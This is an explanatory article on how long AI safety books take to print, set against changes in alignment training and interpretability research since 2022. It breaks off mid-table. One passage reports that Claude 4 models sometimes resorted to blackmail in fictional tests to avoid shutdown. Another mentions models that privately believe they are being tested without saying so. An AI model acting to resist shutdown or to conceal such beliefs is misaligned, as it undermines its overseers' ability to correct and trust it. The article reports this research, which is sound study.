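# Print books on AI safety and the pace of AI safety research

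## The books, the research and the delay between them

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the part of that field concerned with making an AI system pursue the aims people actually have for it. Many printed books now cover both subjects, from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to *Obsolete* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely. A printed book takes a year or more to produce, while the methods of safety research can change within months, so part of a book may be out of date on the day it goes on sale.

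### What the researchers work on

AI safety is a wider term than alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI and ways to make it safe. An AI system can do exactly what its user wants and still be dangerous, for instance when the user wants help with a weapon. Alignment has a technical and a normative side. Lovely, in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, explains the technical side as getting machines to do what you want and the normative side as wanting the right things. He thinks this division leaves out a lot, above all how competition between companies and between states affects good intentions. The techniques described below all concern the technical side.

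Much current work concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, and that write by repeating this prediction. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Language models are a product of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which Lovely says really started working in 2012.

After this first training, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give answers that people rate highly. People compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. In McKenzie's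 interview *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Lovely describes this more briefly as training on "people giving thumbs up and thumbs down". The interview also mentions a weakness of the method, which is that people give flattery a thumbs up too.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a number that measures success, and the machine learns how to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's actions and infers what they want by working out which reward would explain those actions. A machine that sees a cook pour away day-old milk learns only a little about what the cook wants, because the cook may care about health, taste or the rules of the kitchen.

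In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants designers to build machines that are uncertain about the human preferences they have to satisfy. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as one of the approaches in the book. In this approach, a person and a machine share a task, and both are scored by the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

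Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. The model consists of billions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, so reading the code does not help. Researchers instead look for patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. *An AI Safety Glossary for Fellows, Students and Newcomers* has entries for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reconstruct a model's computation piece by piece), probing and steering vectors. A probe is a small separate model that tests whether the activity carries a given piece of information. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to the activity to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

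### Popular books and textbooks

Popular books are written for general readers, while textbooks are written for courses. The book trade classes *Obsolete* as "General/trade", and Lovely wanted it to bring any reader up to speed. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Hendrycks, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is meant chiefly for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, according to its entry in the OAPEN library of open-access books. Difficulty does not reliably distinguish the two kinds. AISafety.info lists *Superintelligence* among the books that may take readers much more time, although Bostrom did not write it for a course.

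Textbooks usually go through some form of academic review. The publisher of Hendrycks's textbook ran its review before publication, using anonymous reviewers who knew his name. OAPEN lists the review type as "Proposal". Reviewers of a proposal check the book's plan, so their approval is weak evidence that the finished chapters were up to date when they went to the printer.

Publishers don't send most popular books to referees. An editor works on the text, and the author chooses who else sees it. Lovely joked that his "unbiased panel of early reviewers" consisted of people he knew. Trade reviews, such as Library Journal's review of *Human Compatible*, help librarians and shops decide what to buy, but they normally come too late to change the first printing. University presses, however, normally send even books for general readers to academic referees. Oxford's press published *Superintelligence*,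 and Princeton's published *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

Hendrycks's hardback sells for £82.99 in Britain, while the British hardback of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a popular book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had a list price of £22. In the United States, *Human Compatible* cost $28 in hardback, and Lovely's *Obsolete*, a paperback original, costs $23 from its publisher, OR Books. Hendrycks also offers the full text of his book free on its website. It is a web-first textbook, one whose full text appears online before or alongside the printed edition.

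Textbooks are updated through new editions, but these can be many years apart. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Peter Norvig, is the best-known AI textbook and a standard university introduction to the whole field. Its four editions are dated 1995, 2003, 2010 and 2020, so a student at the end of one of those intervals was using a book seven to ten years old.

Popular books seldom get a numbered new edition. Instead they get a paperback, typically about a year after the hardback. *The Alignment Problem*, by the science writer Brian Christian, came out in October 2020 and in paperback, at $20, in October 2021. The British paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was due on 17 September 2026, a day short of a year after the hardback, at £12.99. A paperback may contain corrections or a new afterword, but its main purpose is to sell the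 same book for less, so a recent publication date does not mean the text is recent.

### The main books

The table gives the first publication date of each book, except that the date for Russell and Norvig is that of the fourth edition.

| Book | Author | Published | What it argues or teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | July 2014 | A machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control, so they must work out how to control it before it exists. |
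| *Human Compatible* | Russell | October 2019 | Machines should be uncertain about what people want, and should therefore defer to them. |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, fourth edition | Russell and Norvig | 2020 | Teaches AI as a whole, from search and logic to machine learning and robotics, with a chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety. |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Christian | October 2020 | Machine-learning systems often go wrong in ways their makers did not intend, and a growing field of research is trying to correct this. |
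| *AI Snake Oil* | Narayanan and Kapoor | September 2024 | Much of the AI on sale, above all software that predicts what individuals will do, does not work as its sellers promise. |
| *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | Hendrycks | December 2024 | Teaches how current AI works, what large-scale risks it carries, and how engineering, economics and governance bear on them. |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, and there is still time to change course. |
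| *Obsolete* | Lovely | September 2026 | AI companies are trying to build a machine that produces labour itself, and the public can and should stop them. |

These authors disagree on many points. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of *Obsolete*, summarises Lovely's account of the debate over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at most paid work. Worriers think such AI is possible and likely to be catastrophic. Accelerationists also think it is possible, and want it as soon as they can get it. Critics doubt that it is possible and tend to dismiss talk of it as hype.

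Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares belong with the worriers. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the critics, although they grant that some kinds of AI work well. Lovely calls himself a reformer, and attributes both the present harms of AI and its possible catastrophes to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. Printing delays affect books from every camp, so a sceptic's list of things that AI cannot do can go out of date as easily as a worrier's account of how to control it.

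### How old the text is

Four terms make it possible to measure the delay. The delivery date is the day the author hands the complete manuscript to the publisher. The freeze date is the last point at which the substance of the text can still change, usually around typesetting or final proofs. The publication gap is the time from the freeze date to the day the book goes on sale. Content age is the publication gap plus the time between publication and the day someone reads the book. The day of publication cancels out of that sum:

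content age = (publication − freeze) + (reading − publication) = reading − freeze

A timeline with invented dates shows the effect.

| Date | Event | Apparent age of the book | Content age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | The author delivers the manuscript | | |
| 1 September 2025 | The text freezes | | 0 |
| 1 March 2026 | The book goes on sale | 0 | 6 months |
| 1 March 2028 | Someone reads it | 2 years | 2 years 6 months |

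The text in the last row is at least half a year older than the two years a reader would infer from the "2026" on the title page. Authors write most of a book before they deliver it and change only parts of it afterwards. Lovely worked on *Obsolete* for nearly three years and Christian on *The Alignment Problem* for four, so a chapter drafted in the first year and never revised can be far older than the freeze date implies.

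Catalogue dates can also make a book seem newer than its text. Hendrycks's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* was already available online when the Center for AI Safety invited applications, due by 31 May 2024, for a course based on it. The hardback followed on 31 December 2024. OAPEN dates the book 2025, and the paperback has a publication date of 22 June 2026. Unless Hendrycks revised the text for the paperback, it was about two years old by then.

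Publishers seldom announce a freeze date, so outsiders have to infer it. An early pre-order page is weak evidence. CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre, posted *Stuart Russell’s New Book Now Available on Amazon for Pre-Order* (2019) on 20 May for a book due on 8 October, and he may well have been correcting proofs in between. An early review is better evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared while the book was still on pre-order, so a text complete enough to review existed before the American publication date of 16 September 2025. Reviewers often work from uncorrected proofs, though, so small changes may have followed.

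The publication gap matters less the later someone reads the book. *Superintelligence* appeared on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)* entry. By December 2026 the text is more than twelve years old, so a few months more or less in production make no practical difference to someone reading it then. AISafety.info still recommends the book for its arguments, but warns that Bostrom wrote it before deep learning became dominant and so did not discuss large language models.

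When someone reads a new book soon after its release, the delay before publication can account for most of the age of its content. *Obsolete* was postponed more than once. An early bookseller's listing gave its release date as 2 October 2025. Before the first copies were due in May 2026, Lovely announced that he had finished the book, and he expected a general release on 23 June. It reached the shops on 15 September. If the text was final at the end of April and he did not change it during the last postponement, someone who reads it three months after publication is reading a text that is seven and a half months old, and four and a half of those months passed before the book went on general sale.

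## How a manuscript becomes a printed book

A publisher usually needs nine months to a year to turn a finished manuscript into a book on sale, according to *How long does the production process take?*, advice for new authors from the Association of University Presses. It also mentions production cycles as short as eight months and as long as eighteen. Most individual presses are close to the nine-to-twelve-month range. UC Press' *Life of a Book* gives eight to ten months from final manuscript to publication. Boydell & Brewer's *Tamesis Books Author Guidelines* gives ten or eleven months, and University of Minnesota Press generally takes ten to twelve, but both count only up to the finished book, which reaches shops later.

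All these periods start when the author delivers the final manuscript. At a university press, the author has already submitted the book once and revised it in response to reviewers, which adds several months to the wait.

### Peer review and editing

In peer review, the publisher sends the manuscript to outside experts, who advise on whether to publish it and what the author should fix. AUPresses says this takes three to six months, or longer if the revised manuscript needs a second round. Much of that time goes to finding reviewers and waiting for their reports. Fred Appel, an editor at Princeton University Press, told Gershon in *Review Time* that he may need weeks to find reviewers for a manuscript, and that he then typically asks for reports within eight weeks. The author responds to the reports and revises the manuscript, and a board has to approve the project. UCL Press' *Peer review*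 describes a quicker process, with one reviewer and two to three months between the draft and the final manuscript. Until the end of this stage, the author can change anything, including the order of the chapters and the main argument.

Trade publishers usually skip this step. Yudkowsky and Soares instead tested their book on focus groups. Soares writes in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that these were mostly people who knew nothing about the subject, because he and Yudkowsky were writing for a broad audience and had already argued at length with informed sceptics. Such readers can point out confusing passages but not outdated ones.

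Line editing comes next. An editor at the publisher works through the text sentence by sentence and also checks whether each chapter serves its purpose. Christian told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that he delivered *The Alignment Problem* in October 2019 and that line editing took until the following January. Narayanan and Kapoor did much of this work before delivering *AI Snake Oil*. They recall in *FAQ about the book and our writing process* (2024) that they sent each chapter to their editor, Hallie Stebbins, as they completed it. She made a couple of edits or suggestions per paragraph on average, and repeatedly asked how the material related to the book's theme. Authors can still replace whole pages during line editing, so they can add new research results.

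A copyeditor, often a freelancer, then corrects grammar, spelling and inconsistencies and asks the author about unclear passages. Whitworth University's *General Publication Schedule* allots six weeks for this. Boydell & Brewer usually has the edited text back within three months of receiving the manuscript. The author then reviews the edits, which takes two weeks at Whitworth. Manuscript Works' *What Happens At Your Publisher After Your Final Manuscript Is Approved*, an author's account of her own book's production, gives three weeks as typical.

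This review affects how current the book is more than any later step does. Princeton University Press' *Production Editorial* calls it the author's "last opportunity to make any substantive changes", and University of Georgia Press' *Summary of the Publishing Process* has the same rule. At both presses, the freeze date is therefore the day the author returns the copyedited manuscript, shortly before typesetting begins.

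### Typesetting, proofs and index

The typesetter turns the manuscript into pages with fixed line breaks and page numbers. Whitworth allows three weeks for the first set, and Boydell & Brewer allows between three weeks and two months, depending on how complex the text is. The author then receives page proofs, usually a PDF that looks like the printed book. Princeton, Boydell & Brewer and UBC Press (*Overview of the Production Process*) give authors three to four weeks to read them.

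The author, or an indexer hired by the author or the press, compiles the index during the same weeks, because the page numbers come from the proofs. From then on, adding a paragraph takes the typesetter's time and can also push later text onto other pages and make the index wrong. UBC Press forbids any change that affects the page numbering, and charges the author if one happens anyway.

Christian met the same limit at Norton, a trade publisher. He told Wiblin and Harris that once the manuscript is delivered, the changes an author can make get smaller and smaller. After typesetting, new text must have the same shape as the text it replaces so that it fits the same part of the page, which he called "a fascinating little constraint" for a writer. An author can swap one example for another of equal length, but has no room to explain a new method.

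Several presses also charge for late changes. Boydell & Brewer may pass on the extra typesetting cost if corrections add more than 10% to the original bill. Princeton may charge a fee when an author's changes exceed the number allowed in the contract. ASP, which publishes astronomy conference proceedings, bills a volume's editor $50 for each editorial correction in proof.

A publisher may refuse a change in proof even if the author is willing to pay for it. Princeton accepts corrections of misprints and factual errors at this stage, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date. It is less clear that this rule covers a passage that was right when written but is now out of date, such as a description of a training method that researchers have since replaced. Updating such a passage usually means rewriting it, and Boydell & Brewer refuses rewriting in proof, "however minor".

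Checking proofs catches mistakes that everyone has missed. The author at Manuscript Works received hers five months after submitting the manuscript, and found badly formatted back matter and an old version of the book's only image. Christian got one more check by recording the audiobook himself. While reading aloud, he found a sentence in which someone at the publisher had left fragments of two different edits, and he corrected it in time.

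### Printing, distribution and the sales season

After the final corrections, the publisher sends the files to the printer, checks a last proof and approves the print run. Printing, binding and shipping can take months, according to Princeton University Press. Georgia gives each book a release date, when its warehouse starts shipping copies, and a publication date, when the press expects shops to have them.

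The table shows Whitworth's timetable, which begins after peer review and the final revisions. The table's last column applies the rules of Princeton and Georgia because Whitworth's schedule gives only the durations.

| Step | Weeks | Ends in week | What the author can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyediting | 6 | 6 | Nothing until the text comes back |
| Author's review of the copyediting | 2 | 8 | Substance, for the last time |
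| Preparation of first proofs | 3 | 11 | Nothing |
| Author's review of first proofs | 2 | 13 | Misprints and errors of fact |
| Preparation of second proofs | 2 | 15 | Nothing |
| Author's review of second proofs, with index and proofreading | 4 | 19 | Misprints, errors of fact and the index |
| Final corrections | 2 | 21 | Nothing new |
| Printing, binding and delivery to the warehouse | 12 | 33 | Nothing |
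| Distribution to shops and online sellers | 4 | 37 | Nothing |

If the substance stops changing in week 8, the publication gap is 29 weeks, or nearly seven months, which is more than three quarters of the schedule. Nobody works on the text during the last 16 of those weeks, which follow the final corrections.

Selling the book takes up much of the same period. Georgia issues a catalogue for each six-month season and presents the season's books to its sales representatives, review media and the buyers for large retailers and wholesalers. The press therefore has to decide on a price and a description long before it has copies to ship. Collective Ink, a trade publisher, says its schedule takes ten months because it has to supply the price, page count, sales copy and cover well in advance. A late chapter would change the page count, which would upset the sales plan as well as the typesetting.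 One author, writing at Manuscript Works, noticed a preorder link for her book about eight months before the estimated release date, around the time she was reviewing the copyedited text.

### Three production histories

The histories of three of the main AI books show these steps in practice. Authors supplied most of the dates, and each recorded different steps.

| | *The Alignment Problem* | *AI Snake Oil* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
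|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | October 2019 | September 2023 | Unknown |
| Final manuscript after peer review | No such step | January 2024 | No such step |
| Start of typesetting | March 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |
| End of proofs | Between March and June 2020 | May 2024 | Mid-May 2025 or later |
| Printing | Finished by June 2020 | Unknown | First printing planned for mid-June 2025 |
| On sale | 6 October 2020 | September 2024 | 16 September 2025 |
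| Delivery to sale | About 12 months | About 12 months | Unknown |
| Publication gap | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 8 months | At least 3 months, if printing kept to plan |

Christian's record is the most complete. After line editing, copyediting began in January 2020 and typesetting in March. Norton had manufactured the book by June and published it on 6 October. Typesetting to publication took six to seven months, close to the 29 weeks in Whitworth's timetable. Finished copies existed for about the last four of those months. Christian does not explain that final wait, but distribution and the sales season are the obvious candidates.

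*AI Snake Oil* also took twelve months from first delivery to sale, but the time was divided differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's manuscript went through peer review between September 2023 and January 2024. Six reviewers, three of them anonymous, sent more than 30 pages of comments, which Narayanan and Kapoor spent a couple of months addressing. The book was published eight months after the final manuscript, though Princeton tells its authors to expect a year.

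The freeze date of *AI Snake Oil* is harder to determine. Final proofs were ready in May 2024, four months before publication, but Princeton allows no changes of substance once the authors have returned the copyedited text. The authors do not say when they returned it, but it must have been between January and May, so the substance froze more than four months but less than eight before publication.

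The available dates for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cover only the final stage of production. Soares announced the book on 14 May 2025. He expected a first printing in mid-June and a second in mid-July, and told readers that endorsements had to arrive before 30 May to appear in or on the book. Someone who asked about the Chinese translation was told that the English text was still in final proofreading and that the translators had not started. So the proofs were still open in mid-May and, if printing went to plan, closed by mid-June, three to four months before the book's sale date. The content may have been settled earlier, and outsiders can't calculate the book's full time at the publisher, Little, Brown, without knowing when the manuscript was delivered.

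Translation adds a further delay. Translators usually wait for the final text, so it is even older by the time foreign readers get it. In the exchange about the Chinese edition, one commenter thought it might be worth spending $8,000 to start the translation before proofreading was over. The translations were still in progress on the day of the American release, according to *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

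### Slow writing and slow publishing

Publishers account for only part of the time a book takes. Christian committed full-time to *The Alignment Problem* in the summer and autumn of 2016, and he prepared a first draft during a residency in 2017, according to *Brian Christian*, a page from MacDowell, the American artists' colony that hosted him. He delivered the manuscript in October 2019. Writing the book therefore took about three years, and publishing it took about one more.

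By his own estimate, the book was about 18 months overdue when he decided to hand it in. He had planned a tenth chapter, on how a machine should serve several people who want different things, but dropped it because he had run out of time and space. If he delivered the book 18 months late, his deadline was around April 2018. If he had met it and production had still taken a year, the book would have come out in the spring of 2019.

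The 18-month delay moved the freeze date and the sale date by the same amount, so the publication gap stayed at six to seven months and the text was no staler on publication day. Readers waited longer, but Christian could include research from 2018 and 2019 that a punctual book would have missed. However, any page left unrevised from the 2017 draft would have been about three years old when the book went on sale.

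Narayanan and Kapoor were quicker, starting *AI Snake Oil* in mid-2022 and delivering it a little over a year later. Narayanan had an early version of the thesis in 2019, and the two had been publishing related research since 2020. They attribute their speed partly to settling the structure first, since a change that affects several chapters is much harder to make than a change within one. The book spent almost the same amount of time being written as it did with the press. A faster printer would therefore have shortened the whole process noticeably, while most of Christian's four years would have remained.

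Yudkowsky and Soares's project cannot be split into writing and production. MIRI described 18 months of mostly hidden work up to the release, which puts the start around March 2024. In a comment on Soares's announcement, someone who had helped with the book said he had read an early draft a year earlier and that it had been heavily revised since. Writing and production together took half as long as Christian's writing alone.

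### What the months buy

Editing and printing account for only part of a year's lead time. The literary agent Rachelle Gardner argued in *Why is Publishing So Slow?* (2011) that sales and marketing are the biggest reason for long lead times, which she put at 12 to 18 months from contract to release. The marketing staff read the book, send advance copies to reviewers and place it in trade catalogues. The sales staff visit shops' buyers months before release. Sometimes the publisher has no free place on its list for another year and a half, so the book has to wait.

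Some of her readers were not convinced. A first-time novelist replied that his agent had told him to expect no marketing help even from a major publisher, and asked how marketing could then delay his book. Another reader thought publishers were slow because they had been able to get away with it. A third thought it was silly to publish technology books that were already a year and a half old on release. The novelist has a point about books that publishers barely promote, but it applies less to the AI books here, which their authors and publishers promoted heavily in the months before release. Narayanan and Kapoor gave about 50 talks, interviews and podcasts in a couple of months around publication, and reported the week after release that *AI Snake Oil* had sold about 8,000 copies.

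Collecting endorsements takes time because well-known people have to read the book before the cover goes to the printer. When Soares made his announcement, he already had praise from the actor Stephen Fry and the writer Tim Urban. More arrived later, including a comment from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and MIRI could still use these online after the print deadline.

Copies that individual readers preorder count towards the first week's sales, which determine the book's place on the best-seller lists. Preorders also influence how many copies the publisher prints. A larger stock gives the publisher and shops a reason to promote the book and display it prominently, which sells more copies. Soares passed on an estimate that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of reaching a best-seller list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be a big deal.

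This is why a campaign begins before the book is printed. Yudkowsky and Soares offered two online events to people who had preordered, starting with a conversation between Soares and Urban on 10 August. MIRI also ran a competition for advertisement designs. Lovely likewise asked for individual preorders in *Help me launch Obsolete* (2026), explaining that bulk orders generally do not count towards best-seller rankings.

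The delay before publication is particularly awkward for authors who expect a catastrophe. In a comment on Soares's announcement, a reader who had not followed AI closely since GPT-3 wrote that a friend was terrified and had recommended the book. The reader asked why the authors would wait four months if they believed the threat was imminent, and said he or she would read a digital copy that same day. Another commenter guessed that the authors were waiting to collect preorders.

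A MIRI employee rejected that explanation. "We're not delaying", the employee wrote, explaining that this was about as fast as the publishing industry goes and that a more typical schedule would have added 3 to 20 months. MIRI had expected self-publishing to reach a much smaller audience. The employee accepted that waiting until September was "a real cost", but thought it was hard to avoid if the book was to reach many people who wouldn't hear of it from a friend on LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place. The authors would have released the book immediately if that hadn't meant losing the benefits of a leading publisher and a conventional media tour.

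The known dates largely support this. Three months from the first printing to the shops is slightly less than the sixteen weeks in Whitworth's timetable. But "as fast as the publishing industry goes" is too strong as a general statement, because Gardner describes "fast track" books, usually by celebrities or on very newsworthy subjects, for which everyone at the publisher puts other work aside. They skip the long marketing campaign and rely on existing publicity. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to create that publicity, so a fast track would have given up much of what they had gone to a large publisher for.

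The employee's case therefore depends on the size of the audience. Releasing a digital file in May would have given the reader who asked for it the argument four months sooner. The authors waited for a chance to reach people who had never heard of them, without knowing in May whether the publicity would work. In the meantime, the employee directed the reader to *The Problem*, a free introduction that MIRI had recently put online.

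## How fast safety techniques change

A publication gap of three to eight months makes a book out of date only where its subject changes in that time. Since 2022, developers have several times changed how they train language models to behave well, though each new method has kept large parts of the older ones. Interpretability researchers have changed direction more sharply. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, were the main project of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2024 but a low priority in 2025.

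### Training methods since 2022

RLHF is older than chatbots such as ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017 and used it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each request, and these rankings supplied the feedback for RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of the new model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues kept the older step of training on written examples and added human feedback after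 it.

In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human judgments of harm in this process with a model's judgments. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful. They gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers, such as asking for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and the reward model learned about harm from these choices instead of human ones. About ten short principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues wrote that their method "partially replaces" RLHF. People still judged which answers were helpful, and the method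 kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from May 2023, removed both of those. In RLHF, the reward model gives every answer a score r, and the scores of two answers, A and B, predict which one people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and equal scores give one half. Reinforcement learning then searches for the language model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the best model for any given reward has a known formula. They turned the formula round, so that the reward can be read off the model:

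r(A) = β log [π(A) / π₀(A)] + β log Z

Here π(A) is the probability that the new model gives answer A to a particular request, and π₀(A) is the same probability for the starting model. Z is expensive to calculate, but it depends only on the request. It is therefore the same for both answers and drops out when one subtracts r(B) from r(A). If A is the answer people preferred, the developer only has to adjust the language model to make this quantity small:

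loss = −log σ( β log [π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log [π(B) / π₀(B)] )

Suppose β is 1 and the new model gives answer A twice as often as the starting model did, and answer B half as often. The formula then implies an 80% chance that people prefer A. If people chose A, further training raises that figure.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at summarising and single-turn dialogue. It needs the same human comparisons as RLHF and pursues the same goal, so it changed the training method but not the underlying idea. It also did not displace reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), published nearly two years later, treats DPO as an alternative to RLHF, and later methods from OpenAI and Anthropic still use reinforcement learning.

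The methods of 2022 and 2023 trained a model only on answers or preferences that followed from the rules, so it had to infer the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published on 20 December 2024, describes a way to teach the text of the rules directly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave the model each request with the relevant safety rules, collected the reasoning and answers, and deleted the rules from the records. After training on these records, the model could recall the rules and reason about them without being given them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that had access to the rules. The method replaced human-labelled answers in safety training and kept the final stage of RLHF in an altered form.

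On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) described the earlier one as centred on explicit principles and guardrails, and Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) that the company was moving away from a simple list. The new text, about 20,000 words long, explains the values that Anthropic wants the model to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that it has "a crucial role" in training. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2026), Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning (training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has therefore replaced the document but kept the two training stages that Bai and colleagues used in 2022.

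The most recent step began when Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family in mid-2025, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests in which an engineer was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 8 May 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was RLHF on ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters in its initial training, much of it probably from science fiction.

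Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of chats in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that these methods are "not a replacement for good RL training".

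### Interpretability since 2023

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each pattern of activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic drew wide attention to the technique in 2023. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called sparse autoencoders an effective way to find interpretable features and proposed a better design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which said in a progress update from this period that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

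Nobody had a list of a model's true features to compare the results with, so in early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried the tool on a practical task. They used it to detect requests with a harmful purpose, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, was nearly perfect. A detector built on a single feature of a sparse autoencoder could not fit even its training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

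The team responded by giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had put too much into them. It kept the autoencoders as one tool among others. The same features had helped the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, saw less value in that use, because simpler methods gave them similar results when they looked for faults in data. By February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) could cite several negative results, and it raised the question in its subtitle of whether the technique beats random baselines.

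On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced a wider change. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of models to problems whose solution would directly help to make AI safe. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said one influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

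Anthropic's team meanwhile worked on several tools at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published on 7 May 2026, introduced one that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together and rewards descriptions that carry more information. Because the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

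Sparse autoencoders also stayed in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) listed them among the foundations of most current tools, along with probes, steering vectors and models that describe activity in words.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, set out new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain fully how those parts work together. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling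 out its reasoning, so people who only read that reasoning may miss more. According to Lindsey, the shift in priorities took place over the year before the announcement.

In interpretability, researchers' aims changed more than their tools did. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both gave up full explanation as their main goal, about a year apart, but the technique most closely tied to that goal remained in everyday use.

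### What changed while the books were at the press

The table compares these events with the publication gaps of five books. It includes a method only if it belongs to one of the two sequences above. The models are prominent examples, not a complete list. The row for *Obsolete* covers only methods.

| Book | Publication gap | What came out in the gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Problem* | March to 6 October 2020 | OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (28 May) | 1 model, 0 methods |
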